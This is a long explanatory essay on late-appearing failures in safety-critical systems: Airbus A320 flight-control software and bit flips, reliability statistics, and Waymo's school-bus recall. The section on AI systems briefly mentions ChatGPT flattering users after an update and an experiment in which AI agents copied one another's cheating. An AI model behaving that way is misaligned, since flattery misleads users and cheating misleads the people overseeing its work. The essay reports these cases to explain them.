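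The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. They turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and of the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if ELAC 2 fails. JetBlue reported an "ELAC 2 pitch fault" to the FAA, and said that the recorded flight data pointed to this computer and that mechanics had replaced it. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably happened while one ELAC was handing over to the other.

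### How a particle changes a number

Cosmic rays constantly strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of particles, including neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, but if it hits an atom in a computer chip, it can knock loose charged fragments. A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as a small voltage or charge. If the fragments release enough charge in the cell, the stored value flips. Engineers call this a single event upset. The chip is undamaged, and the error disappears the next time the computer writes to that cell.

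The effect depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, while flipping the second-highest changes it by 16,384. If each unit stood for a thousandth of a degree of elevator movement, the first error would be too small to notice, but the second would be more than 16 degrees.

Such flips are probably common. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to almost ten times its normal level, and experts estimated that aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, according to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. That suggests about six per hour per gigabyte on a normal day. If, for illustration, each of an aircraft's two ELACs had one megabyte of memory, 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would have nearly 600 flipped bits a day in their ELACs. The true figure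 depends heavily on the type of chip, but designers clearly have to expect flipped bits.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Dewi Daniels, a software safety engineer who helped write the industry's standard for airborne software, describes the usual defences. Some satellites use chips hardened against radiation, but airliners do not, because these chips are bigger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits calculated from the data so that the computer can find and repair a flipped bit. This does not protect the processor's own registers and cache, which hold the numbers it is working on.

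The main defence is therefore to do the same calculation more than once. With three channels, a voter can discard the odd result. Each ELAC has two channels, one to command and one to monitor, so it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which channel is right, and it has to give up control to another computer.

Software can also protect against data corruption. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear system, for which EASA required software protection even though the system already had redundant channels. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

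### An update meant to prevent loss of control

The suspect software was version L104 for the ELAC B hardware model. Airbus listed it as new in *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalogue of safety upgrades. The update addressed weaknesses that had contributed to earlier accidents. One new function limited how far a pilot could raise the nose in alternate law with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Another kept the envelope protections working, though less effectively, if both flight augmentation computers failed. AirAsia Flight 8501 had lost both computers before its copilot pulled the nose too high.

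Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes two limits on nose-up attitude, both of which vary with altitude. The higher limit applies while the pilot holds the stick back, and the lower one is the highest attitude the aircraft will maintain once the pilot releases the stick. These limits make a stall less likely but can't rule it out, because they restrict the nose's attitude rather than the angle of attack.

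Earlier ELAC updates had also been safety measures. According to FAA directives, European regulators had made versions L97+ and L99 compulsory because these versions improved monitoring of the angle-of-attack sensors. An airline that refused every update to keep well-proven software would also have kept the older faults.

In its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus wrote that only the combination of ELAC B and L104 was vulnerable. Earlier software on the same hardware was unaffected, as was all software for a different model, ELAC E. Particles strike a chip the same way whatever program it runs, so L104 presumably catches the resulting errors less well than the earlier software did.

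Airbus has not published the details. Daniels guesses that L104 contained a new function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. That would explain why going back one version solved the problem, but so would many other programming mistakes. Responsibility for the code is also unclear. Thales makes the ELAC, but according to a contributor to the safety engineers' thread, the company told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software supporting the function in question.

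### Six thousand aircraft in three days

Airbus sent the alert on 28 November 2025, 29 days after the incident. EASA issued an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), the same day, and it took effect on 29 November. Airlines had to remove L104 from affected aircraft before the next flight, but could fly each aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a maintenance site. The FAA issued a matching order.

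The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, or 60 per cent of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). It included all aircraft of the newer "neo" series with L104, but older aircraft with L104 only if they also had upturned wingtips, called sharklets, or a function that moves control surfaces to relieve the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain this selection. Its worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to overload the structure, so the recalled aircraft may have had less strength to spare.

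The remedy was to return to the previous software version, L103+. On most aircraft, mechanics could load it into the existing computers. Airbus allowed three hours of labour, which the FAA priced at $255 per aircraft in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), not counting parts. But some ELACs cannot accept new software on board, and some aircraft lack the equipment to load it. Mechanics had to replace both computers on these aircraft with units that already contained L103+. Aviation Week estimated that about 1,000 aircraft, mostly the oldest, needed this replacement. The replacement units were existing ELAC Bs, so nobody had to design or certify a new computer, although news reports called this a hardware fix.

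The disruption varied by airline. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had corrected all but four of its 209 affected aircraft, and easyJet had finished. The Colombian airline Avianca, with 70 per cent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled about 90 flights. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft remained, so airlines had corrected more than 98 per cent of the affected aircraft in three days.

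EASA knew of 17 blocked-probe incidents before Flight 447 but did not require airlines to replace the probes. In 2025 it acted after one incident with no serious injuries, mainly because the worst case was more severe. EASA had accepted that iced probes were a "major" failure, whereas the FAA warned that the ELAC fault could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. That would be a "catastrophic" failure, which is allowed to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

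A rough calculation shows why a single event was enough. If all 6,000 aircraft had flown with L104 for two years, at 3,000 hours a year, they would have flown 36 million hours with one known pitch-down. This almost certainly overstates L104's use, since airlines installed it gradually. At one pitch-down per 36 million hours, the software could meet the catastrophic limit only if no more than about one pitch-down in 28 destroyed the aircraft. One event gives a very uncertain rate, but nobody had evidence that the odds were so favourable. It also helped that a proven alternative was available at once, which was not the case with the speed probes.

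### Was the Sun responsible?

Airbus attributed the problem to solar activity from the start. In its public statement of 28 November, Airbus (2025) wrote that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", and its alert to airlines mentioned solar flares.

Scientists who monitor space weather found nothing unusual on 30 October. In *Expert comment*, Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer (2025), who study radiation effects on electronics at the University of Surrey, called the statement "somewhat puzzling" and wrote that the aircraft would have met only the normal level of radiation for its altitude. The SIDC noted that no burst of solar protons was under way in late October, and judged a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause.

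In both explanations a particle flipped a bit, but they differ over where the particle came from. The measurements are strong evidence against Airbus's wording on the source. The evidence that a particle flipped a bit at all is weaker. According to the SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a radiation upset. This method would miss any cause Airbus didn't test, and a flipped bit leaves no physical trace to confirm it. The ATSB could neither prove nor exclude a particle strike on Qantas 72. Dyer, who advised that investigation, suspects one there too, according to *Struck by a cosmic ray*, an article on Space.com.

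Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so every flight with L104 carried some risk, and an immediate recall makes more sense than it would if only solar flares could trigger the fault. In that case, airlines might have managed the risk by keeping aircraft on the ground or flying lower during the few days a year when the Sun was active enough.

The solar storm of 11 November came before the recall, while the affected aircraft were still flying with L104. Airbus and the regulators mention no second pitch-down, but this is almost no help in choosing between the two explanations, because another pitch-down during the storm was very unlikely. At eight flying hours a day, about 2,000 of the 6,000 aircraft would have been in the air at any moment. Two hours at ten times the normal radiation would have exposed them to as many particles as 40,000 hours of ordinary flying. At one event in 36 million hours,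 the chance of another pitch-down was about 0.1 per cent.

Ryden and Dyer describe a 1956 storm that was 100 times as intense as the one in November 2025, or roughly 1,000 times the normal level. An hour of a storm that strong would expose those 2,000 aircraft to as many particles as two million normal hours. Dyer thinks manufacturers have become complacent because, before November 2025, the Sun had produced no storm comparable to that month's for 20 years. Much of the electronics now in service has therefore never been exposed to a storm like the one in 1956.

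Official documents from 2026 are more cautious than Airbus's first statement. The NTSB's preliminary account lists a concern with the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. In July, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which again lists a computer malfunction only as a possible factor. The NTSB does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026.

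### New software on a proven type

The A320 had been in service for 37 years, but mostly with other versions of its software. A participant in the safety engineers' thread remarked that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The plane's long record still gave reason to trust the parts that L104 had not changed, such as the wings and hydraulics. But the new functions and their protection against flipped bits had only been in service since airlines installed the update, and the failure came within about two years.

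The flaw behind the Qantas dives had been in the A330 since its first delivery, so the aircraft's long record included flights on which the flaw could have appeared. But A320 flights made before the L104 software was introduced could not have revealed a flaw in that software, however many there were.

Wear, such as the cracked solder on Flight 8501, affects one aircraft at a time, but the L104 software update put the same weakness into 6,000, much as a new model version reaches every user of an AI product. Both ELACs on each aircraft ran L104, so although a single particle could not hit both computers, the backup had no better protection than the computer it replaced. However, because the aircraft shared the software, one incident revealed the problem for the whole fleet, and returning to one earlier version could correct it.

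A slower rollout of the update would probably not have exposed the flaw. A trial on 100 aircraft for a year would have produced about 300,000 flight hours. At one event in 36 million hours, the chance of seeing a pitch-down during such a trial is less than 1 per cent, and even at five times that rate it is about 4 per cent. Flipping bits in the computer on the ground would be a better test, because engineers would not have to wait for a particle to hit the right cell.

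Going back to L103+ removed the protections that L104 had added to the recalled aircraft. In early 2026 the nose-attitude limit was active on 20 per cent of the A320 family and on no A330s, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). The aircraft that still had it presumably used ELAC E or fell outside the recall. Going back was still sensible, because the lost functions help only on the rare flights when the normal protections fail and a pilot then pulls the nose too high, while the weakness in L104 was present on every flight.

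## Why some failures appear late

The weakness behind the JetBlue dive had been in airline service for about two years at most, and the one behind the Qantas dives for about 16. Both aircraft types had good records when the failure came. How much such a record should have reassured anyone depends on why the failure did not appear sooner. In some cases a small, constant risk has by chance not yet caused a failure, while in others the risk was lower in the past and has grown.

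| Flight | Weakness | Time in service | Earlier signs | Why it came late | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (2008) | Software that could accept two false readings | About 16 years | The same air data unit had failed in 2006 | Rare combination | Probably constant |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Probes that iced up, and pilots not trained for the result | 11 years for this probe model | 17 blockages by the end of 2008 | Safe recoveries hid the danger; gaps in training | Reported blockages rose in 2008 |
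| Lufthansa 1829 (2014) | Protection that trusted two frozen sensors | Up to 26 years | Frozen sensors in 2008 and 2012 | Rare combination | Probably constant |
| AirAsia 8501 (2014) | Cracked solder, and a crew who lost control after a reset | Solder trouble known since 1993 | 23 logged faults in 2014 | Wear; safe recoveries; gaps in training | Rose on this aircraft |
| JetBlue 1230 (2025) | New software with weak protection against flipped bits | About two years at most | None known | Changed program | Rose with the update |

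The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of use. Incident counts support the entries for Air France and AirAsia. The other entries are inferences from how each fault worked.

### Rare combinations

If a flaw that has been in a design since the first delivery causes failures at a constant rate of r per hour, independently of one another, then

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−rT)

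The A330 and A340 fleet had one known dive like the Qantas one in about 28 million flight hours. If that was the true rate, the fleet had an 84 per cent chance of flying its first 5 million hours without a dive and an even chance of flying 19 million hours without one, so the long wait needs no special explanation. After 5 million hours, an engineer would most likely have seen no dives, just as in a fleet without the flaw.

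Conditions that are each fairly common can be very rare in combination. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each present on one flight in a thousand, it happens about once in a billion flights. All fly-by-wire jets had made only about 293 million flights by the end of 2025. The Qantas dive required both a rare fault in an air data unit and unlucky timing between two false values.

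Large programs seem to contain many faults of this kind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as starting with a limited number of design faults, each of which causes failures at its own rate. Testers and users meet the frequent ones first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In one set of test data, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

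A fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of operation appears about once in 44 million hours. The owner of a single computer will probably never see it, but 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would encounter it about once every two and a half years.

The same model shows which faults matter most after long service. Suppose that engineers correct each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with rate r is still there after T hours with probability e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

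r·e^(−rT)

An undiscovered fault is expected to add the most risk when r = 1/T, where r is the fault's failure rate per hour and T is the number of hours already flown. Engineers have probably found the much more frequent faults by then, and the much rarer ones add little risk. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes from faults expected about once in the time already flown. Each can add at most 0.37/T failures per hour, so ten unknown faults would add at most about 1.3 failures per ten million hours to a fleet that had flown 28 million. New kinds of failure keep appearing as T grows, even though the total risk falls.

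Years in service are a poor measure of T because fleets grow. If the number of fly-by-wire airliners had risen steadily from zero in 1988, about two thirds of their flight hours up to 2025 would have come after the loss of Flight 447. A failure that appears after two decades may therefore come fairly early in the fleet's total use.

### How much a clean record can prove

In practice nobody knows the true rate, so the useful calculation runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a fleet has flown T hours without a certain kind of failure. A rate that would have made this less than 5 per cent likely is hard to believe. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

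r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

After 28 million flight hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in ten million hours. That is the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure, but a hundred times the maximum for a catastrophic one. Lowering the bound to one in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, three to five times as many hours as all fly-by-wire airliners had flown by the end of 2025.

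A single failure still leaves the rate very uncertain. For one failure in 28 million hours, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about one per 550 million hours to one per 6 million.

Testing before delivery covers far fewer hours than service does, so it is even less likely to reveal a rare failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

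Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate for each version, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

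Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For a person who starts with no knowledge of the rate, t₀ hours without failure give

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If a system has run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failure is one half, and the chance that it will run for ten times as long is only 9 per cent. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion, or there must have been strong reasons to trust the design from the start.

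Littlewood and Strigini stood by this conclusion in a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers then have to ask whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and what evidence people can collect about it.

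In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) considered software simple enough that it might contain no dangerous faults. They made the least favourable assumption about how often it would fail if it did contain some. Someone who is initially 50 per cent sure that the software has no such faults can, after a year without failure, be at least 80 per cent confident of another such year. This lower bound falls to about 60 per cent for the next ten years and approaches 50 per cent over longer periods, because one year without failure is weak evidence against a fault that causes a failure only once in several decades.

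*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to a growing fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the assessor is initially 90 per cent sure that the vehicles have no dangerous faults, a period without accidents supports about 95 per cent confidence that five times as much further use will also be accident-free. With a constant number of vehicles, one year without accidents supports that confidence for the next five years. But if new vehicles join at a steady rate, the fleet reaches that amount of further use in about a year and a half.

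These figures are more favorable than 3/T because much of the confidence comes from the initial belief, which may be wrong. An assessor who shared Airbus's belief that the A330's software could handle false spikes from one air data unit would have started out far too confident.

In a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this kind of error into the calculation. Suppose a manufacturer claims that the probability of failure per mission is no more than q₁. The claim has a probability p of being right, and if it is wrong, the probability of failure is at most q₂. The risk on the next mission is then no more than

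p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system's probability of failure is no more than one in a billion, and that it is at worst one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, so a stricter claim would hardly change it. Operation without failure lowers the bound, but slowly. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a claim of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 failure-free missions before the bound falls to one in 10,000.

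The one-in-a-thousand worst case is only an illustration, but the Qantas dives fit the argument well. Airbus may have done the arithmetic for its one-in-a-billion estimate correctly, but its list of causes was incomplete.

### Changes in conditions, equipment and people

If the rate of a failure changes over time, a long record mixes hours flown at different levels of risk. Suppose a fleet flies 28 million hours with almost no risk of a certain failure, and then a change raises the rate to one in a million per hour. After another 500,000 hours, there is still a 61 per cent chance that nobody has seen the failure. Applying the 3/T rule to all the hours would then give an upper bound of about one in ten million per hour, about a tenth of the true rate. Only the 500,000 hours since the change are direct evidence about the current risk, and they give a bound of one in 170,000 per hour.

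An aircraft's conditions of use can change even if the aircraft does not. Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Mechanical engineers can allow for harsher conditions by making a part stronger than it needs to be. This works less well for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when a measurable stress gets too high.

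Solar activity changes over decades, and much of the electronics now flying built up its service record while the Sun was fairly quiet. The rise in reported probe blockages in 2008 may reflect another changing condition, but nobody established whether aircraft were flying through more ice crystals.

Old evidence can keep some of its value after such a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, before any driving, 80 per cent sure for each season that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 10,000. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 in summer. Further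 winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

The ratio of 1,000 to 120 depends on the beliefs chosen for the example. The method also requires some confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, so it would be of little use for a car moving from summer into winter.

Changes to equipment can raise the failure rate gradually, as the cracking solder on AirAsia's rudder limiter did, or all at once. An update like L104 changes the rate on each aircraft the day a mechanic installs it. Such an update can also lower the rate, and is usually meant to. But according to Littlewood and Strigini, some large systems with a long history of repairs reach a point where another fix is as likely to make the program less reliable as more reliable.

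They also give a formula for how far to trust a development process because its earlier products were sound. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After nine sound updates, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that the tenth was faulty. The formula assumes that the updates are similar and that people know the earlier ones were sound, but they cannot be certain of that when failures are very rare.

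The people who deal with failures change as well, and this can raise the accident rate even if the equipment fails no more often:

accident rate = rate of emergencies × probability that the crew fails to recover

Suppose better equipment cuts the rate of emergencies from one per 100,000 flight hours to one per million, while lack of practice raises the chance of a failed recovery from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The accident rate falls by half, although each emergency is five times as likely to end in an accident. An airline that looked only at its accidents would see an improvement and might not notice the loss of skill.

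The evidence that many pilots had never learned to fly by hand at cruising altitude is stronger than the evidence that pilots' skills declined over time. If this training gap had always existed, the chance of a failed recovery was always high, and the accident came late because crews could survive most pitot tube blockages without much skill. If older pilots had learned the skill on conventional aircraft and then retired, the risk in each emergency rose. The investigations do not establish which effect was larger.

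### Harmless incidents

A dangerous fault can occur many times before it causes an accident. If one incident in 50 ended in an accident, an average of 49 harmless incidents would come before the first accident. At that rate, it would be normal for the 17 blockages known before Flight 447 to pass without an accident, since the chance of this would be 71 per cent.

Failures can appear late even if the rates of incidents and accidents stay the same. People recognise the danger late because each safe landing looks like evidence that crews can cope. The record of AirAsia's rudder limiter was misleading in a different way. It was good evidence that the fault itself was nearly harmless, but no evidence about what would happen if a crew pulled the circuit breakers in flight.

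Poor records make harmless incidents even less useful. Bishop and colleagues note that safety assessors would usually prefer to count every event that could have led to an accident, but may have to count only serious accidents because only those are reliably logged. Before Flight 447, for example, Air France crews had not reported some of their losses of airspeed readings.

Even a complete count of failures can leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is a study of safety monitors in self-driving cars, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by staying inactive when there is danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

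### The bathtub curve and what airlines found

Engineers often describe how failure rates change with age using a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate is high at first, as manufacturing and installation defects show up. It then stays low and steady for a long time, and finally rises as parts wear out. According to this model, a failure after many years suggests wear.

Airlines once relied on this idea and overhauled parts at fixed ages. In 1978, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, engineers at United Airlines, published a study of how the airline's equipment failed. For each type of item, they plotted the probability that an item that had survived to a given age would fail in the next interval. They found six patterns, which *Failure probability curves* (Zabawski, 2018) lists as the bathtub curve, wear-out, fatigue, initial break-in, random failure and infant mortality. Older items become more likely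 to fail only in the bathtub, wear-out and fatigue patterns.

According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, 4 per cent of the items followed the bathtub curve and 89 per cent had no wear-out zone. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* puts the share that followed the full curve at 3 to 4 per cent across the United Airlines data, a 1973 study by Broberg and a 1982 US Navy study. Nowlan and Heap, quoted by the engineering site WBDG, concluded that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate". Replacing a sound old part with a new one could even increase failures if the item has a high early failure rate.

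The 89 per cent figure does not prove that these items would never have worn out, because an airline that replaces a part or retires an aircraft early enough will not observe a later rise in the failure rate. The percentages also count types of item, not failures, so a few types that wear out could still account for many failures. But the study is good evidence against treating age alone as a warning sign, or treating the flat part of the curve as safe. In the flat part, the failure rate is constant but above zero, so a failure is as likely in the twentieth year as in the tenth.

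Of the five aviation cases, only the AirAsia solder failure clearly involved wear. The Qantas flaw fits the flat part of the curve. The JetBlue failure looks more like an early one, since the software was new even though the aircraft was 20 years old. An aircraft therefore has no single position on the curve. Its wings, sensors and programs have different ages, and every update starts a new early period for the code it changes.

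### Were these failures ignored rather than late?

One objection to calling these failures "late" is that people knew about the problems and did not act. This objection is strongest for Flight 447. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* describes probe icing as a known deficiency that Airbus and Air France had begun to correct, and says that EASA recognised how severe the events were but did not make new probes compulsory. EASA's own assessment at the time was milder than this suggests, but the incident files already showed that crews were not using the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

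The objection is also partly right about AirAsia and Lufthansa, since broken solder had caused trouble before the AirAsia flight and frozen sensors had before the Lufthansa one. It is wrong about JetBlue, because no earlier pitch-down is known. The 2006 Qantas fault gave mechanics a reason to distrust the air data unit, but not to suspect the flight control software.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Airlines report many minor faults, and most never lead to an accident. Showing that regulators were careless in a particular case requires knowing how many other faults looked just as worrying at the time but stayed harmless. The case for carelessness is stronger than most for the speed probes, because their files contained direct evidence against an assumption in the safety analysis. The AirAsia fault reports contained no such evidence, since even a perfect analysis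 of the limiter would have found only a minor fault.

A failure can also appear late because people ignored earlier warnings. Better use of incident reports could have prevented the loss of Flight 447. Before the Qantas flaw caused its first dive, however, there were no past dives to study, so engineers would have had to find it by analysing or testing the software.

### Do late failures matter if total risk is falling?

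A second objection is that some failures do come late but may not be important. Fatal accident rates for fly-by-wire aircraft are well below those for the previous generation. Bishop and colleagues observe that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades of compulsory incident reporting in aviation. A passenger who avoided fly-by-wire aircraft for fear of an undiscovered flaw would have chosen older, more dangerous ones.

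Late failures are not a reason to reject fly-by-wire, because they did not cancel its benefits. The model of faults with different rates also predicts that total risk will fall even as new kinds of failure appear. But risk fell partly because people responded to late failures. After such failures, airlines replaced the probes, regulators changed stall training, and Airbus rewrote the angle-of-attack software. If they had treated these failures as unimportant because total risk was falling, it would probably have fallen more slowly.

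The total is also a slow way to detect a new danger. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights and about 20 million flights a year, the expected number of fatal accidents involving fly-by-wire jets in three years is 2.4. If a new fault doubled the rate, the expected number would be 4.8, but there would still be a 29 per cent chance of three or fewer, which would look normal. The JetBlue dive did not change the fatal accident rate, but EASA grounded the affected aircraft because of what the same fault could do on another flight.

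## AI systems whose failures appeared after long service

Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 100 million miles, and ChatGPT had been on the market for over two years, when each began to fail in a new way. Doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel may have become worse at finding them without it. In a fourth case, a laboratory experiment with no service record, AI agents copied one another's cheating. The experiment shows how a model that behaves well alone might fail when people use it in a team of agents.

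| Case | Use before the failure | Why it came late | How people found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Over 100 million miles | Changed program | Video, school reports and Waymo's monitoring | Software fix and recall |
| Waymo in a power cut, 2025 | About 170 million miles | Larger fleet and a larger outage | Blocked streets | Outage data for the cars, revised emergency plans |
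| Colonoscopy, 2025 study | Three months of AI in routine use | Possible change in the doctors | Comparison of examinations without AI | Further studies |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Over two years | Changed program | Users' complaints | Return to the earlier version |
| ChatGPT in long conversations, 2025 | Nearly three years | Conditions that short tests miss | Experience in use | Work on stronger safeguards |
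| Teams of AI agents, 2026 | None (experiment) | Changed conditions | Planned tests | Trials of warnings and reviewers |

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while students were getting off. A media report about the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open an investigation in October.

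Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Given this mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo described the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' behaviour, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, the feature had never caused this behaviour before the August release.

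As in the JetBlue dive, the failure appeared late because a long-serving product was running new software. The first known event came about a week after the software was widely deployed, so nearly all of the 100 million miles had been driven on earlier versions. Even the miles driven on the new version overstate its exposure, because most of them included no stopped school bus. The number of stopped school buses the cars had encountered would be a better measure.

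Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why the cars were passing more school buses than before. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on oversight. European regulators had to approve the A320's software before airlines could use it, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency had to approve Waymo's August release. The school-bus failure also happened often enough for engineers to see its rate rising within weeks, whereas the A320 fleet had a single known pitch-down. Airbus could remove its fault by reverting to the previous version, while Waymo wrote new code, which had to be tested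 in service.

### Violations after the fix

The new code did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 by the time of the recall, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the updates sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

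On 12 January 2026, long after the rollout, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. This time the car had stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus during the stop.

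The recall changed the car's balance between waiting and getting out of the way, so it could not have prevented this violation, in which a person gave the car false information. As on the Airbus, the designers had left the uncertain cases to a human without making sure the human would get them right. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370, and has not yet published a final report.

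In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the agency has not published the total and reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

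The cars drove much further after the fix than before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix does not mean that it failed. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives Waymo's total as 127 million miles through September 2025. Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) gives 170.7 million as of December, and Waymo itself gives more than 270 million through June 2026. These totals imply roughly 30 million miles between mid-September and the end of the rollout, and 120 million from then until the end of June.

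If the violation rate per mile had not changed at all, about 80 per cent of the incidents over that whole period would have come after the fix. If the share was 60 per cent, the rate had fallen by more than half:

(60/120) ÷ (40/30) ≈ 0.38

This is only a rough guide, because NHTSA's count may cover a different period and school buses don't run in the summer. But it shows that the regulator's "majority" is consistent with both a useless fix and a fairly good one. The absence of citations since March also doesn't settle whether the fix works, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

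Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over those 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Even if these estimates are right, they could not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it had caused no collisions.

Two more recalls in 2026 concerned situations that cars rarely encounter. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected the water but only slowed the car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo at first restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

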